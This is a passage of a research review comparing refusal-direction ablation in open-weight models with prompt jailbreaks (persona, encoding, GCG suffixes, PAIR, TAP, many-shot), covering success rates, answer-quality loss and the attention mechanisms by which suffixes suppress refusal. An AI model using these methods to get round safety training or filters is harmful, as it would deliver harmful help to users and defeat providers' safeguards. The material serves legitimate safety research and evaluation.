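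The experiment also has no control with an equally large edit along a random direction. Without one, it can't show whether removing refusal caused the optimism or whether any weight change of that size would have. The publisher has not fully disclosed its procedure either, so the edited copies may differ from the originals in more than the deleted direction.

Fafuła caught two such differences. A pilot study seemed to show that abliteration removes doubt, but the original and edited models had been compressed with different software. When Fafuła repeated the test with uncompressed models, the finding did not hold. The edited Gemma also came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła discarded all of that model's forecasts and collected them again with the correct template.

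Only one result in the table, the shift towards optimism, confirms a hypothesis that Fafuła had fixed before collecting the data. Another hypothesis was that the original models would state very low confidence more often, but almost no forecast from any model fell below the threshold. A third, about words of doubt, counts as exploratory because Fafuła completed the list of words only after collecting the forecasts. The findings on average confidence and length are also exploratory.

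The intervals account only for variation between weeks, because the study used one edited copy of each model. Young repeated the search and found that two edits of the same model can differ considerably, so another edited copy of Gemma might show a different shift. All the forecasts were in Polish and came from one role and one task. Fafuła also notes that the models may have become more positive or agreeable in general. The study is good evidence that these two edited models judge differently from their originals, but much weaker evidence that removing refusal makes models optimistic.

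### Willingness and competence

If a refusal counts as a failure, a model's success rate on any task is

$$\text{success rate} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{success rate among answers}$$

Removing refusal raises the first factor, the chance that the model complies, to 1. The second factor, the chance that it succeeds once it complies, depends on what the model can do, and the edit gives it no new knowledge or practice.

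In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured both factors in three sizes of Qwen 2.5 Coder, a programming model. They asked the models to introduce a common database weakness into 70 safe programs (20 web applications and 50 shorter pieces of code). The results could serve as training data for tools that detect such weaknesses. Three automatic tools checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything any tool flagged. The table gives percentages before and after abliteration, averaged over three runs.

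| Model and programs | Refused before | Refused after | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3B, web applications | 0 | 2 | 32 | 25 |
| 3B, shorter code | 7 | 0 | 50 | 48 |
| 7B, web applications | 73 | 0 | 22 | 90 |
| 7B, shorter code | 5 | 0 | 94 | 89 |
| 14B, web applications | 100 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| 14B, shorter code | 100 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Before the edit, the largest of the three models looked the least capable because it refused every request. After the edit, it succeeded on most of them. The smallest model had hardly refused anything, so there was little refusal to remove, and its success rate stayed at half or less. When it failed, it often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code.

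The 7B model's results on web applications most clearly separate willingness to answer from ability. Before the edit, the model answered 16 of 60 requests, and 13 of those answers (81%) succeeded. After the edit, it answered all 60 and succeeded on 90%. With so few answers before the edit, the two rates are compatible with unchanged ability. The edit let the model attempt the other 44 requests, and it did about as well on them as on those it had already accepted.

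Carleo and colleagues had no tests of what each program was supposed to do, so the figures don't measure whether the altered programs still worked. The figures also cover only one model family and one kind of weakness. On a harder task, a 14B model could fall as far short as the 3B model did here.

In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) deleted a refusal direction from the activations of three Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, as the models ran. The rate of unsafe compliance, measured on ten harmful requests per model, rose from 0.10 to 0.47. The average score on 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

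Much of this contrast comes from the different starting refusal rates. The unedited models refused most of the harmful requests, so compliance had plenty of room to rise. They refused only 17% of the defensive tasks, and deleting the direction lowered this to 11%. If a refused task scores zero, the unedited models averaged $0.46 / 0.83$, or about 0.55, on the tasks they attempted. At the same quality of work, 11% refusals would give an overall score of $0.89 \times 0.55$, or about 0.49, which is almost exactly what David and Gervais observed. The result is consistent with the edited models attempting slightly more tasks but being no better at them.

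The results of deleting a random direction support this reading. That deletion also lowered refusals of the defensive tasks to 11%, with a score of 0.47, but left unsafe compliance at 0.10. The large rise in unsafe compliance was therefore specific to the refusal direction, unlike most of the small change on the defensive tasks. Telling the models in the prompt that the work was authorised gave the same refusal rate and score as deleting a random direction.

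These tests are small, and it is uncertain whether skill rises or falls. In a pilot with fewer prompts, deleting the refusal direction lowered the same three models' security scores by 8 to 12 points. Unsafe compliance rose from 3 of 30 answers to 14 of 30. An automatic rule counted an answer as unsafe if it did not refuse and contained language describing a procedure, whether or not the procedure would work. The 0.47 therefore measures willingness, and the harmful answers may have been no more competent than the defensive ones.

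Training changed the scores far more than deletion did. After further training on 240 examples of security tasks, the same models refused none of the defensive tasks and scored 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. Some of that gain may come from the models learning what kind of answer the scoring rules reward. When the researchers ran the repaired code for four of the tasks, one repair passed before training and two passed after.

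## How does the edit compare with prompt attacks in success and quality of answers?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared their edit with published prompt attacks. The edit succeeded about as often as the best attacks on Qwen models, but less often on Llama 2 models unless the researchers removed the system prompt. Many prompt attacks also made the model's answers less accurate, which gave the edit an advantage in quality. That advantage has become small on the most capable models, at least for answering questions.

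### The main families of prompt attack

Prompt attacks exploit gaps in safety training. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* cites a 2023 analysis by Wei and colleagues that described two such gaps. A model's training goals can conflict, because it learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Safety training may also cover fewer kinds of input than the model can understand.

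Role-play attacks mainly use the conflict between goals. They add a character, a story or a claim of authority to a request, so that the model has to comply to stay in the role. Encoding attacks mainly use the gap in coverage. They write the request in a cipher, computer code or a rare language, which the model can read but usually has not learned to refuse requests in.

The other two families search for a prompt that works. Optimised suffixes come from gradient-based searches such as GCG, which can produce a separate suffix for each request, one suffix for many requests, or one meant to work on several models. Refinement by another model needs no gradients. An attacking model phrases the request, a judging model scores the target's answer, and the attacking model uses the score to rephrase the request. PAIR is a well-known method of this kind. TAP, a later one, explores several wordings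 at once and drops the weak ones.

Some of these kinds of attack have stayed effective longer than others. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 prompt attacks on six models, with 100 harmful requests each. They gave attacks of the same kind the same number of attempts per request, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. They also sent the plain requests the same number of times. The table shows the success rates on two of the models, first for plain requests and then for the best attack of each kind.

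| Kind of attack | Attempts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed persona | 5 | 7, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Constraint on the style of the answer | 5 | 7, 38 | 5, 8 |
| Optimised on another model | 15 | 7, 16 | 5, 44 |
| Request disguised as another kind of text or task | 36 | 8, 98 | 6, 60 |
| Written or refined by another model | 80 | 11, 87 | 9, 17 |

Fixed personas did worse than plain requests. Luo and Han suggest that newer safety training covers these personas, since they had succeeded on up to 100% of requests to Vicuna, an older open-weight model. Optimised prompts transferred unevenly. Four of the five methods did no better than plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4, and the fifth accounts for the 44%. The number of attempts differs between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the kinds of attack. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are also no longer recent models.

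### The comparison on HarmBench

Arditi and colleagues tested weight orthogonalisation on the 159 HarmBench requests that need no extra context and don't ask for copyrighted text. They had not used any of these requests to find or choose the refusal direction. Each edited model generated one answer of at most 512 tokens per request, taking the most probable token at each step. The HarmBench classifier then judged the answers.

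Arditi and colleagues took their results for the prompt attacks from the original benchmark study, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). *HarmBench* compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and found none that worked well on all of them. The table shows the attack success rates that Arditi and colleagues published, in percent. All were measured with the model's default system prompt except those in the second column.

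| Model | Edit | Edit, no system prompt | Suffix for each request | One suffix for all requests | Refinement (PAIR) | Plain request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 8.7 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 58.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 51.5 | 9.5 |
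| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | – | – | 54.5 | 8.5 |

On the two smaller Qwen models, the edit and the suffixes made for each request succeeded about equally often. The differences between them are far smaller than the standard error, which is about 3 percentage points for a rate near 79% on 159 requests. The edit clearly succeeded more often than automated refinement on all three Qwen models.

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the rates for the prompt attacks appear to cover all 200 standard HarmBench requests, including 41 that the benchmark sets aside for development. Mazeika and colleagues report the two groups separately as well. For the suffixes on Llama 2 7B, the rates were 32.1% on the 159 test requests and 43.9% on the other 41, and combining them gives the published figure:

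$$\frac{159 \times 32.1 + 41 \times 43.9}{200} \approx 34.5$$

On the 159 requests alone, the suffixes and the edit both scored 79.2% on Qwen 7B. Refinement scored 56.6% on Qwen 7B and 6.9% on Llama 2 7B. The mismatch therefore doesn't change any of the conclusions.

The methods differ much more in the amount of work they require. The suffix method runs a new optimisation for every request, and PAIR holds a new exchange with the target model each time. The edit is made once and applies to every request, so it is fairer to compare it with a single suffix optimised for many requests at once. The edit scored higher than that suffix on Llama 2 7B and the two smaller Qwen models, and slightly lower on the two larger Llama 2 models. On those larger Llama 2 models, a suffix optimised across several models scored higher than both, at 13.0% and 15.2%.

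### Why the system prompt matters

Removing the system prompt raised the edit's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 22.6% to 79.9% and slightly lowered it on Qwen 7B. HarmBench keeps each model's default system prompt, which makes sense for a hosted model because the provider writes that prompt and users can't delete it. Someone who has the weights also controls the system prompt, so the results without it are more relevant to them, and those results show the edit working on both model families.

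Llama 2's default prompt tells the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues first suspected that this difference explained the gap, so they gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models. Success fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B model.

They then tried 12 different system prompts on each of the edited 7B models. The success rate averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). The researchers conclude that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts, and they leave a fuller explanation to later work.

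The edit may remove Llama 2's trained tendency to refuse but leave its ability to follow a prompt instruction to avoid harmful content. This is consistent with later work on other models by Wang and colleagues, who found that refusals a model had been told to give were much harder to control through a few directions. Nobody has tested this explanation on the edited Llama 2 models.

The edit's 79.9% should not be compared with the suffixes' 34.5%, although the two appear side by side in the published results, because the suffixes were tested with the system prompt and the edit without it. A person running Llama 2 at home could also remove the system prompt before using a suffix, and Park and colleagues' results show how much this model's system prompt can affect a prompt attack. A fair comparison would test both attacks with and without the system prompt, but Arditi and colleagues report only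 three of those four results.

Prompt attacks on Llama 2 have also improved since the 2024 comparison. In Luo and Han's tests on a Llama 2 model, the most effective disguises worked for 97% to 100% of harmful requests, compared with 9% when the requests were written plainly. These attacks had 36 attempts per request and the edited models had one, so the result doesn't show that prompt attacks work better than the edit. But it does mean that prompt attacks scored low in the 2024 comparison partly because of the methods used at the time and partly because of the model's strength.

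### Why published success rates are often not comparable

Recent success rates for edits and prompt attacks can't be reliably compared if they come from studies that define success differently. For this reason, Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Surgery*, declined to use published rates to compare other attacks with their own, which changes a model's activations as it runs. Many studies count any non-refusal as a success, while Jenny and colleagues count only answers that a person could act on. An attack could therefore score far higher in another study than in theirs without producing any additional useful answers.

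Their second reason is effort. Their method has a component that a person prepares by hand for each request. In the main experiment they prepared one version, and the success rate for requests related to cyberattacks was 39.8%. When they allowed up to three versions, the rate rose to 69.1%, although the method and the model were the same and the answers were not necessarily more useful. If another study had reported 55% for a different attack, that attack would have looked better than theirs with one version but worse with up to three.

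Studies also summarise repeated attempts in different ways. Some average over all attempts, some count a request as a success if any attempt works, and some bundle several variants of an attack and count a success if any variant works. If an attack gets three attempts at each of two requests and succeeds once on each, the average success rate is 33%, but the share of requests with at least one success is 100%. In Luo and Han's tests on Vicuna, a weakly protected model, plain requests succeeded on 58% of the list within five attempts and on 98% within eighty. On Claude Sonnet 4, the same increase in attempts raised the rate only from 5% to 9%.

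Mazeika and colleagues found that the limit on answer length can change the measured success rate by up to 30% when success is measured by searching for refusal phrases, because a longer answer has more room for one. They therefore fixed the limit at 512 tokens. They also tested whether automatic judges could handle unusual answers, such as those that begin with a refusal and then comply, and found that many judges in earlier use could not. Such errors are a particular risk when comparing an edit with a prompt attack, since edited models often comply and add a warning.

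Chouldechova and colleagues divide unsound comparisons into those that compare unlike things and those that rely on poor measurements. The 2024 comparison does well on measurement, because it tested the edit and the prompt attacks with the same judge, the same length limit and nearly the same requests. It does less well at comparing like with like, because the amount of work that went into each request varied between attacks. The results support the claim that the edit was competitive with the prompt attacks of early 2024, but not a precise ranking.

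### The first measurements of the jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT reported signs in 2024 that jailbreaks make answers worse. Models scored lower on ordinary MMLU questions when jailbreaks were applied. But the models would have answered those questions anyway, whereas Nikolić and colleagues tested models that they had first made to refuse the questions.

The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. For Llama 3.1 models, they used either a system prompt instruction or further training to make the models decline mathematics or biology questions. The third method relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. The researchers reworded school mathematics problems to be about weapons or drugs, keeping the numbers and solutions the same, and the model refused about 93% of them. To check that the odd subject matter didn't itself make the problems harder, they also wrote a version about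 unicorns and potions and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. Remaining refusals don't count as wrong answers, so the tax is separate from the success rate. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. When the researchers used a system prompt to make it refuse, the attack with the highest tax, 91%, reduced its accuracy to about 8%.

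That attack was PAIR. TAP, the other method in which a second model rewrites the prompt, also reduced accuracy substantially, even though the researchers had told the rewriting model to leave the question alone and change only the text around it. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but it got past the refusals on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one of the tests.

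The share of questions that an attacker gets answered correctly is the success rate multiplied by $A_{\text{jail}}$, the accuracy of the answers when the attack succeeds. An attack that gets past 99% of refusals with 8% accuracy yields correct answers to about 8% of the questions, while one that gets past 40% with 90% accuracy yields 36%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much accuracy it lost, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence that an attack is more useful.

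When the researchers undid the refusal training by training the models further on ordinary questions and answers, the models recovered nearly all their accuracy, so the refusal training itself did not cause the loss of accuracy seen under jailbreaks. Harder problems did not consistently increase this loss. PAIR removed more than 80% of Llama's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but even more on school mathematics. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose refusals came from real safety training, the largest loss was 26%.

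Nikolić and colleagues did not test directional ablation, but its loss on GSM8K can be calculated in the same way from Arditi and colleagues' scores. The loss is 4% or less for 12 of their 13 models and 13% for the other, Qwen 7B. The measurements are not quite the same, because Arditi and colleagues' unedited models did not refuse the GSM8K problems.

Further training allows a more indirect comparison between the edit and prompt attacks, since Nikolić and colleagues found that its tax was close to zero. Arditi and colleagues compared it with ablation on Llama 3 8B, and both nearly eliminated refusals. The model's average loss in predicting its own original answers to harmless instructions, where lower is better, rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after ablation and to 0.273 after further training on harmful examples. Ablation therefore disturbed ordinary behaviour less than further training did, and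 a similar kind of training had almost no measured tax. In 2025 it was reasonable to conclude that an edit usually gave better answers than the more elaborate prompt attacks.

### The tax on more capable models

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported different results for the company's own models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* covers 28 prompt attacks and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Many of the attacks came from outside experts whom Anthropic pays to look for weaknesses, and 19 of the 28 used some form of encoding. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as requesting an explanation first, and kept the best result for each attack.

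Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points) at its longest thinking setting. The true losses may be slightly larger, because an attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which of ten ways of asking worked best.

Much of the improvement came from models getting better at reading encoded text. In transcripts from three of the models, accuracy closely followed how well the model had decoded the prompt, with a correlation of 0.79. Opus 4.5 could read several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. The loss in accuracy from attacks without encoding shrank much sooner, dropping sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then staying below 10% in the plotted examples. Attacks that added more text to the prompt generally reduced accuracy more.

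The loss of accuracy also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, the attacks removed 12.0% of accuracy on a test that mostly requires recall and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require more reasoning. The researchers measured how much each test requires reasoning by comparing each model's score with and without it. Reasoning added 1 point on the first test and 25 points on the second. They suggest that a complicated prompt takes up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They did not test this explanation, and with only five sets of questions they call the pattern suggestive.

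Prompt attacks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the attacks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40%, so the 7.7% figure may not apply to agents.

This trend seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the tax was no lower for the larger ones. Differences between the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. The 2026 study used fixed templates and precomputed strings, and none of its attacks had a second model rewrite each request, which was the approach with the highest tax in the 2025 study. Greater capability can help a target model decode a difficult cipher, but not recover a detail lost in rewriting. The falling tax is therefore well supported for encoding, role-play and similar attacks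 on Claude models, but untested for refinement by a second model.

### How much of the edit's advantage in answer quality is left?

The edit's advantage in answer quality has always depended on the prompt attack. In 2025 it was very large over attacks in which another model refined the prompt, which could reduce a model's accuracy by nine tenths, and close to zero over many-shot jailbreaking. The typical loss from prompt attacks has since changed. The average loss of 7.7% on Opus 4.6 is not far from the losses of up to 4% that the original edit usually caused on school mathematics, and it is smaller than the loss Young measured after one edit of Yi 1.5 9B.

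An average over 28 attacks also overstates how much accuracy a skilled attacker would lose, because they would choose an attack that both works and preserves accuracy. The strongest attack in the 2026 study barely reduced accuracy. The edit has therefore lost nearly all of its earlier advantage for answering questions with the most capable models.

The edit's advantage in answer quality probably holds on weaker models. Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy on average under prompt attacks, and many open-weight models that people run on their own computers are no more capable than that. An edit that leaves prompts in plain language spares these models from having to decode them. The advantage is less certain on tasks that require long reasoning. Prompt attacks reduce accuracy more on such tasks, but edits can also do more damage, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found with reasoning models.

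The evidence above compares different attacks on different models. Neither study of the jailbreak tax included an edit to the refusal direction, and people outside Anthropic can't edit the Claude models. The missing experiment would apply both an edit and several prompt attacks to one capable open-weight model that had been made to refuse questions with known answers. Both studies also use harmless questions in place of harmful ones, on the assumption that a loss of accuracy on the harmless questions predicts the loss on harmful ones, which is plausible but hard to check safely.

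### Practical trade-offs

The methods also differ in how much work they take. The edit is made once, and after that the user can ask for things normally. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5. A fixed prompt template takes a little work for each request, while searching for a prompt that works may take dozens of attempts. On a hosted model, those attempts cost money and give the provider more chances to notice.

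Jenny and colleagues note that developers often block known prompt attacks when they update a model, which is consistent with the poor results of fixed personas on newer models. A fix may still stop only one family of attacks. After Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist automated attacks, suffixes made for each request succeeded on none of the 200 standard requests, but PAIR still succeeded on 57.5%. Developers can't repair edited copies of an open-weight model through updates.

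Deleting the refusal direction does not affect separate filters, so they would still block some harmful answers if a company hosted an edited model behind them. A prompt attack on a hosted model has to get past both the model's refusals and the filters. Anthropic's current filters blocked most of the 28 attacks in the 2026 study, including many that the model itself could decode and answer.

The table compares an edit to an open-weight model that someone runs privately with two kinds of prompt attack on a hosted model.

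| | Edit to the weights | Fixed prompt template | Prompt found by search for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per request | None after the edit | Little | Many attempts or optimisation steps |
| Persistence | Lasts as long as the edited copy | Lasts until the provider changes the model or its filters | The same, and the prompt may suit only one request |
| Answer quality | Usually close to the original, with larger losses after some edits | Small average loss on the most capable models, about a third on a weaker one | Depends on the method, with losses of up to 92% from refinement in 2025 |
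| Visibility to the provider | None | The provider can see prompts and answers | The same, and repeated attempts may stand out |
| Can the provider patch it? | Not in copies that people already have | Often | Often, but other kinds of search may still work |
| Do separate filters still apply? | Only if the person running the model keeps them | Yes | Yes |

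## Do prompt attacks and activation edits disable the same mechanism?

Prompt attacks and activation edits have overlapping but not identical effects on the refusal mechanism. Adding an adversarial suffix and deleting the refusal direction both leave a model with little refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The suffix keeps the signal from building up, while the edit removes it regardless of its strength. Some other prompt attacks also weaken the model's representation of harm, and at least one seems to succeed while the refusal signal is still present.

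### How a suffix weakens the refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix that reliably stopped a small model, Qwen 1.8B, from refusing. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token of the prompt and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with the random strings. The suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

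To find out why, they looked at individual attention heads. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. If a head gives token $i$ the weight $\alpha_i$ and takes the vector $v_i$ from it, its output $o$ contributes the following amount along the refusal direction $r$:

$$r \cdot o = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(r \cdot v_i), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

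The researchers picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. Normally these heads put much of their attention weight on the words of the request. When the suffix was added, that weight moved to the suffix, and the heads contributed far less to the refusal direction.

Suppose each token of the request supplies 10 along the refusal direction and each token of the suffix supplies 0. An attention head that gives the request 80% of its attention contributes 8 along that direction. If the suffix reduces the request's share to 20%, the head contributes 2. Directional ablation leaves the attention weights unchanged and sets the head's contribution along that direction to 0. The suffix and the edit therefore act on the same signal at different points. The edit works regardless of the request's wording, whereas a suffix has to draw attention away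 from each new request.

This analysis is observational and covers only one suffix and one model. Arditi and colleagues did not restore the heads' attention to see whether refusals came back.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. They then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention to the suffix from different parts of the text that follows it. Almost every attack failed when they blocked attention from the template tokens at the end of the prompt. The attacks still failed when the researchers also forced the answer to open with a word such as "Sure", so the suffix does more than produce an agreeable first word.

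The reverse test used 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

In a third test, Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. The success rate of a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B, while MMLU scores fell by no more than a point. These experiments show that suffixes work through attention at the template tokens, but not which directions the suffixes strengthen or weaken there. The evidence linking suffixes to the refusal direction therefore still comes mostly from the one suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined.

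### How a model can represent harm and still comply

An earlier result seems to conflict with this account. Zou and colleagues found that adding a suffix to the prompt cut Vicuna 13B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 99% to 16%. Yet their harmfulness direction in the model's activations still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 90% accuracy. They concluded that the model's compliance was not due to mistaking the instructions for harmless ones.

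Both results can be true because Arditi and colleagues measured a direction that controls refusal, while Zou and colleagues measured one that tracks harmfulness. Models represent refusal and harmfulness separately, and some jailbreaks weaken only the refusal signal, so Zhao and colleagues could use the harmfulness signal to detect them. On Qwen 2, their detector correctly classified 75% of prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

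A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix placed after the request can't change the activations at the request's tokens. Whatever the model has computed there about harm remains available, and the suffix can only affect how much of it reaches later tokens.

Activations along a direction may also be too weak to trigger refusal even when they still separate harmful from harmless requests accurately. Suppose harmful requests average 6 along some direction and harmless ones average 1, and a suffix lowers both by 4. The averages are now 2 and −3, so the groups are still easy to tell apart. But if the model refuses only requests above 5, it no longer refuses a typical harmful one.

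A second experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that a suffix leaves the later steps of refusal intact. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal inside Vicuna with the suffix in the prompt, refusals of harmful instructions rose from 16% to 83%, and the model still followed 92% of harmless ones. Strengthening the signal should work less well after directional ablation, which erases the refusal direction at every layer. If the signal leads to refusal through that direction, ablation will block its effect.

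### Do other prompt attacks work the same way?

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured attention under three attacks on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. For each attention head, they divided the attention the request received inside the attack prompt by the attention it received alone. During a GCG attack on Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. Any added text takes some attention from a request, but the suffix GCG added was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length doesn't explain the fall.

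The other two attacks were many-shot jailbreaking and AutoDAN, which refines a written template around the request. Hu and colleagues replaced part of the attack text with the letter "x" and restored it in steps to imitate a gradual attack. As more of the text was restored, the attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. This is weaker evidence, because ordinary text might also attract more attention than a row of x's.

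Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with other text added to a request, including random words, historical facts and a handwritten jailbreak. They measured how much the added text contributed to the attention output at the last template token. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other additions. Many attacks may draw attention away from the request, but optimised suffixes do so unusually strongly.

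Attacks also differ in which signals they weaken. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B as it processed three kinds of successful jailbreak prompt. The table shows the results at a late layer, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are almost at right angles.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | Present | Suppressed |
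| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona attack most resembles deleting the refusal direction, since the model still represents the request as harmful. PAIR is the hardest to reconcile with a single shared mechanism because the model complied even though the refusal signal stayed active. This also conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. However, measurements at one late layer may not capture everything that affects whether the model refuses. PAIR also changes the request, so a weaker harmfulness signal may partly reflect a milder request.

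Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal returned once the model began to answer, strongly for the persona and PAIR attacks and moderately for the code attack. The refusal signal had also risen by then, but too late to stop the answer.

### When an answer format suppresses refusal

Refusal can also disappear under an ordinary test instruction. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on these questions with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they usually refused the same questions without the options.

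The instruction to answer with a single letter caused most of the change. The researchers measured refusal by the probability that Llama's answer would begin with "I", because 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other answers began that way. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, adding the instruction to a multiple-choice prompt lowered this probability from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

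Part of this drop is expected because a model that follows the instruction has to begin its answer with a letter from A to D. But the activations changed too. For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The instruction therefore seems to keep the refusal signal low, as a suffix does, even though the instruction is readable and was not optimised. In Qwen, the difference was much smaller and the samples were small.

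Epifantsev and colleagues attribute the effect to competition between choosing an answer letter and refusing. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect.

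This modestly supports the explanation. Probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer must raise that of others. Disabling random heads doesn't control for this, because it barely lowered the probability of the correct letter. About a third of the lost probability went to "I", more than an even spread over the vocabulary would give it, but refusal remained rare. In Qwen, the test did not restore refusal.

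### Do the same models resist prompts and tampering?

Researchers can also compare attacks by applying them to many models and checking whether the same models resist each one. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 models derived from Llama 3 8B and trained to lose hazardous biological knowledge, a process called unlearning. They saved eight versions from each of eight unlearning methods and added one published model. They measured the knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, so the experiment tests whether attacks recover suppressed knowledge rather than whether they overcome refusal.

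They attacked every model in 11 ways. The five input attacks were GCG, an older gradient-based search, a search without gradients, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. The six tampering attacks were:

- adding an optimised disturbance to the vectors that represent the input tokens
- adding one to the activations at an inner layer
- removing the 15% of weights that matter least
- further training on harmless text
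- further training on biology papers through small added matrices, a method called LoRA
- further training of all the weights on biology papers

Directional ablation, which deletes a direction from the model's activations, was not among them. The closest is the disturbance at an inner layer, which adds a vector to the activations.

The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest input attack on each raised accuracy only to between 27% and 39%. The strongest tampering attack raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. The eighth reached only 36%, but its training had badly damaged the model's ability to write. For six methods, one training step on harmless biology papers recovered more than 25 percentage points. One step can hardly teach that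 much biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Che and colleagues then asked how many separate kinds of robustness the results reveal. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy that model $i$ regains under attack $j$, and $\bar{A}_j$ the average for that attack. Principal component analysis approximates the whole table with a few scores $u_{ik}$ per model and weights $w_{jk}$ per attack:

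$$A_{ij} - \bar{A}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{3} u_{ik}\,w_{jk}$$

When the researchers gave more weight to models with more successful unlearning, three components explained 89% of the variation. Three components would usually explain much less if resistance to each attack were unrelated to resistance to the others. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

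However, the two kinds of attack can succeed on the same models without sharing a mechanism. Most of the 65 models are successive versions from eight training runs, so much of the correlation may come from how far the unlearning had progressed. Results in the paper's appendix suggest a more limited overlap. Success rates of the input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, while those of the tampering attacks were generally less correlated, both with one another and with the input attacks. The researchers infer that tampering tests a model through different mechanisms.

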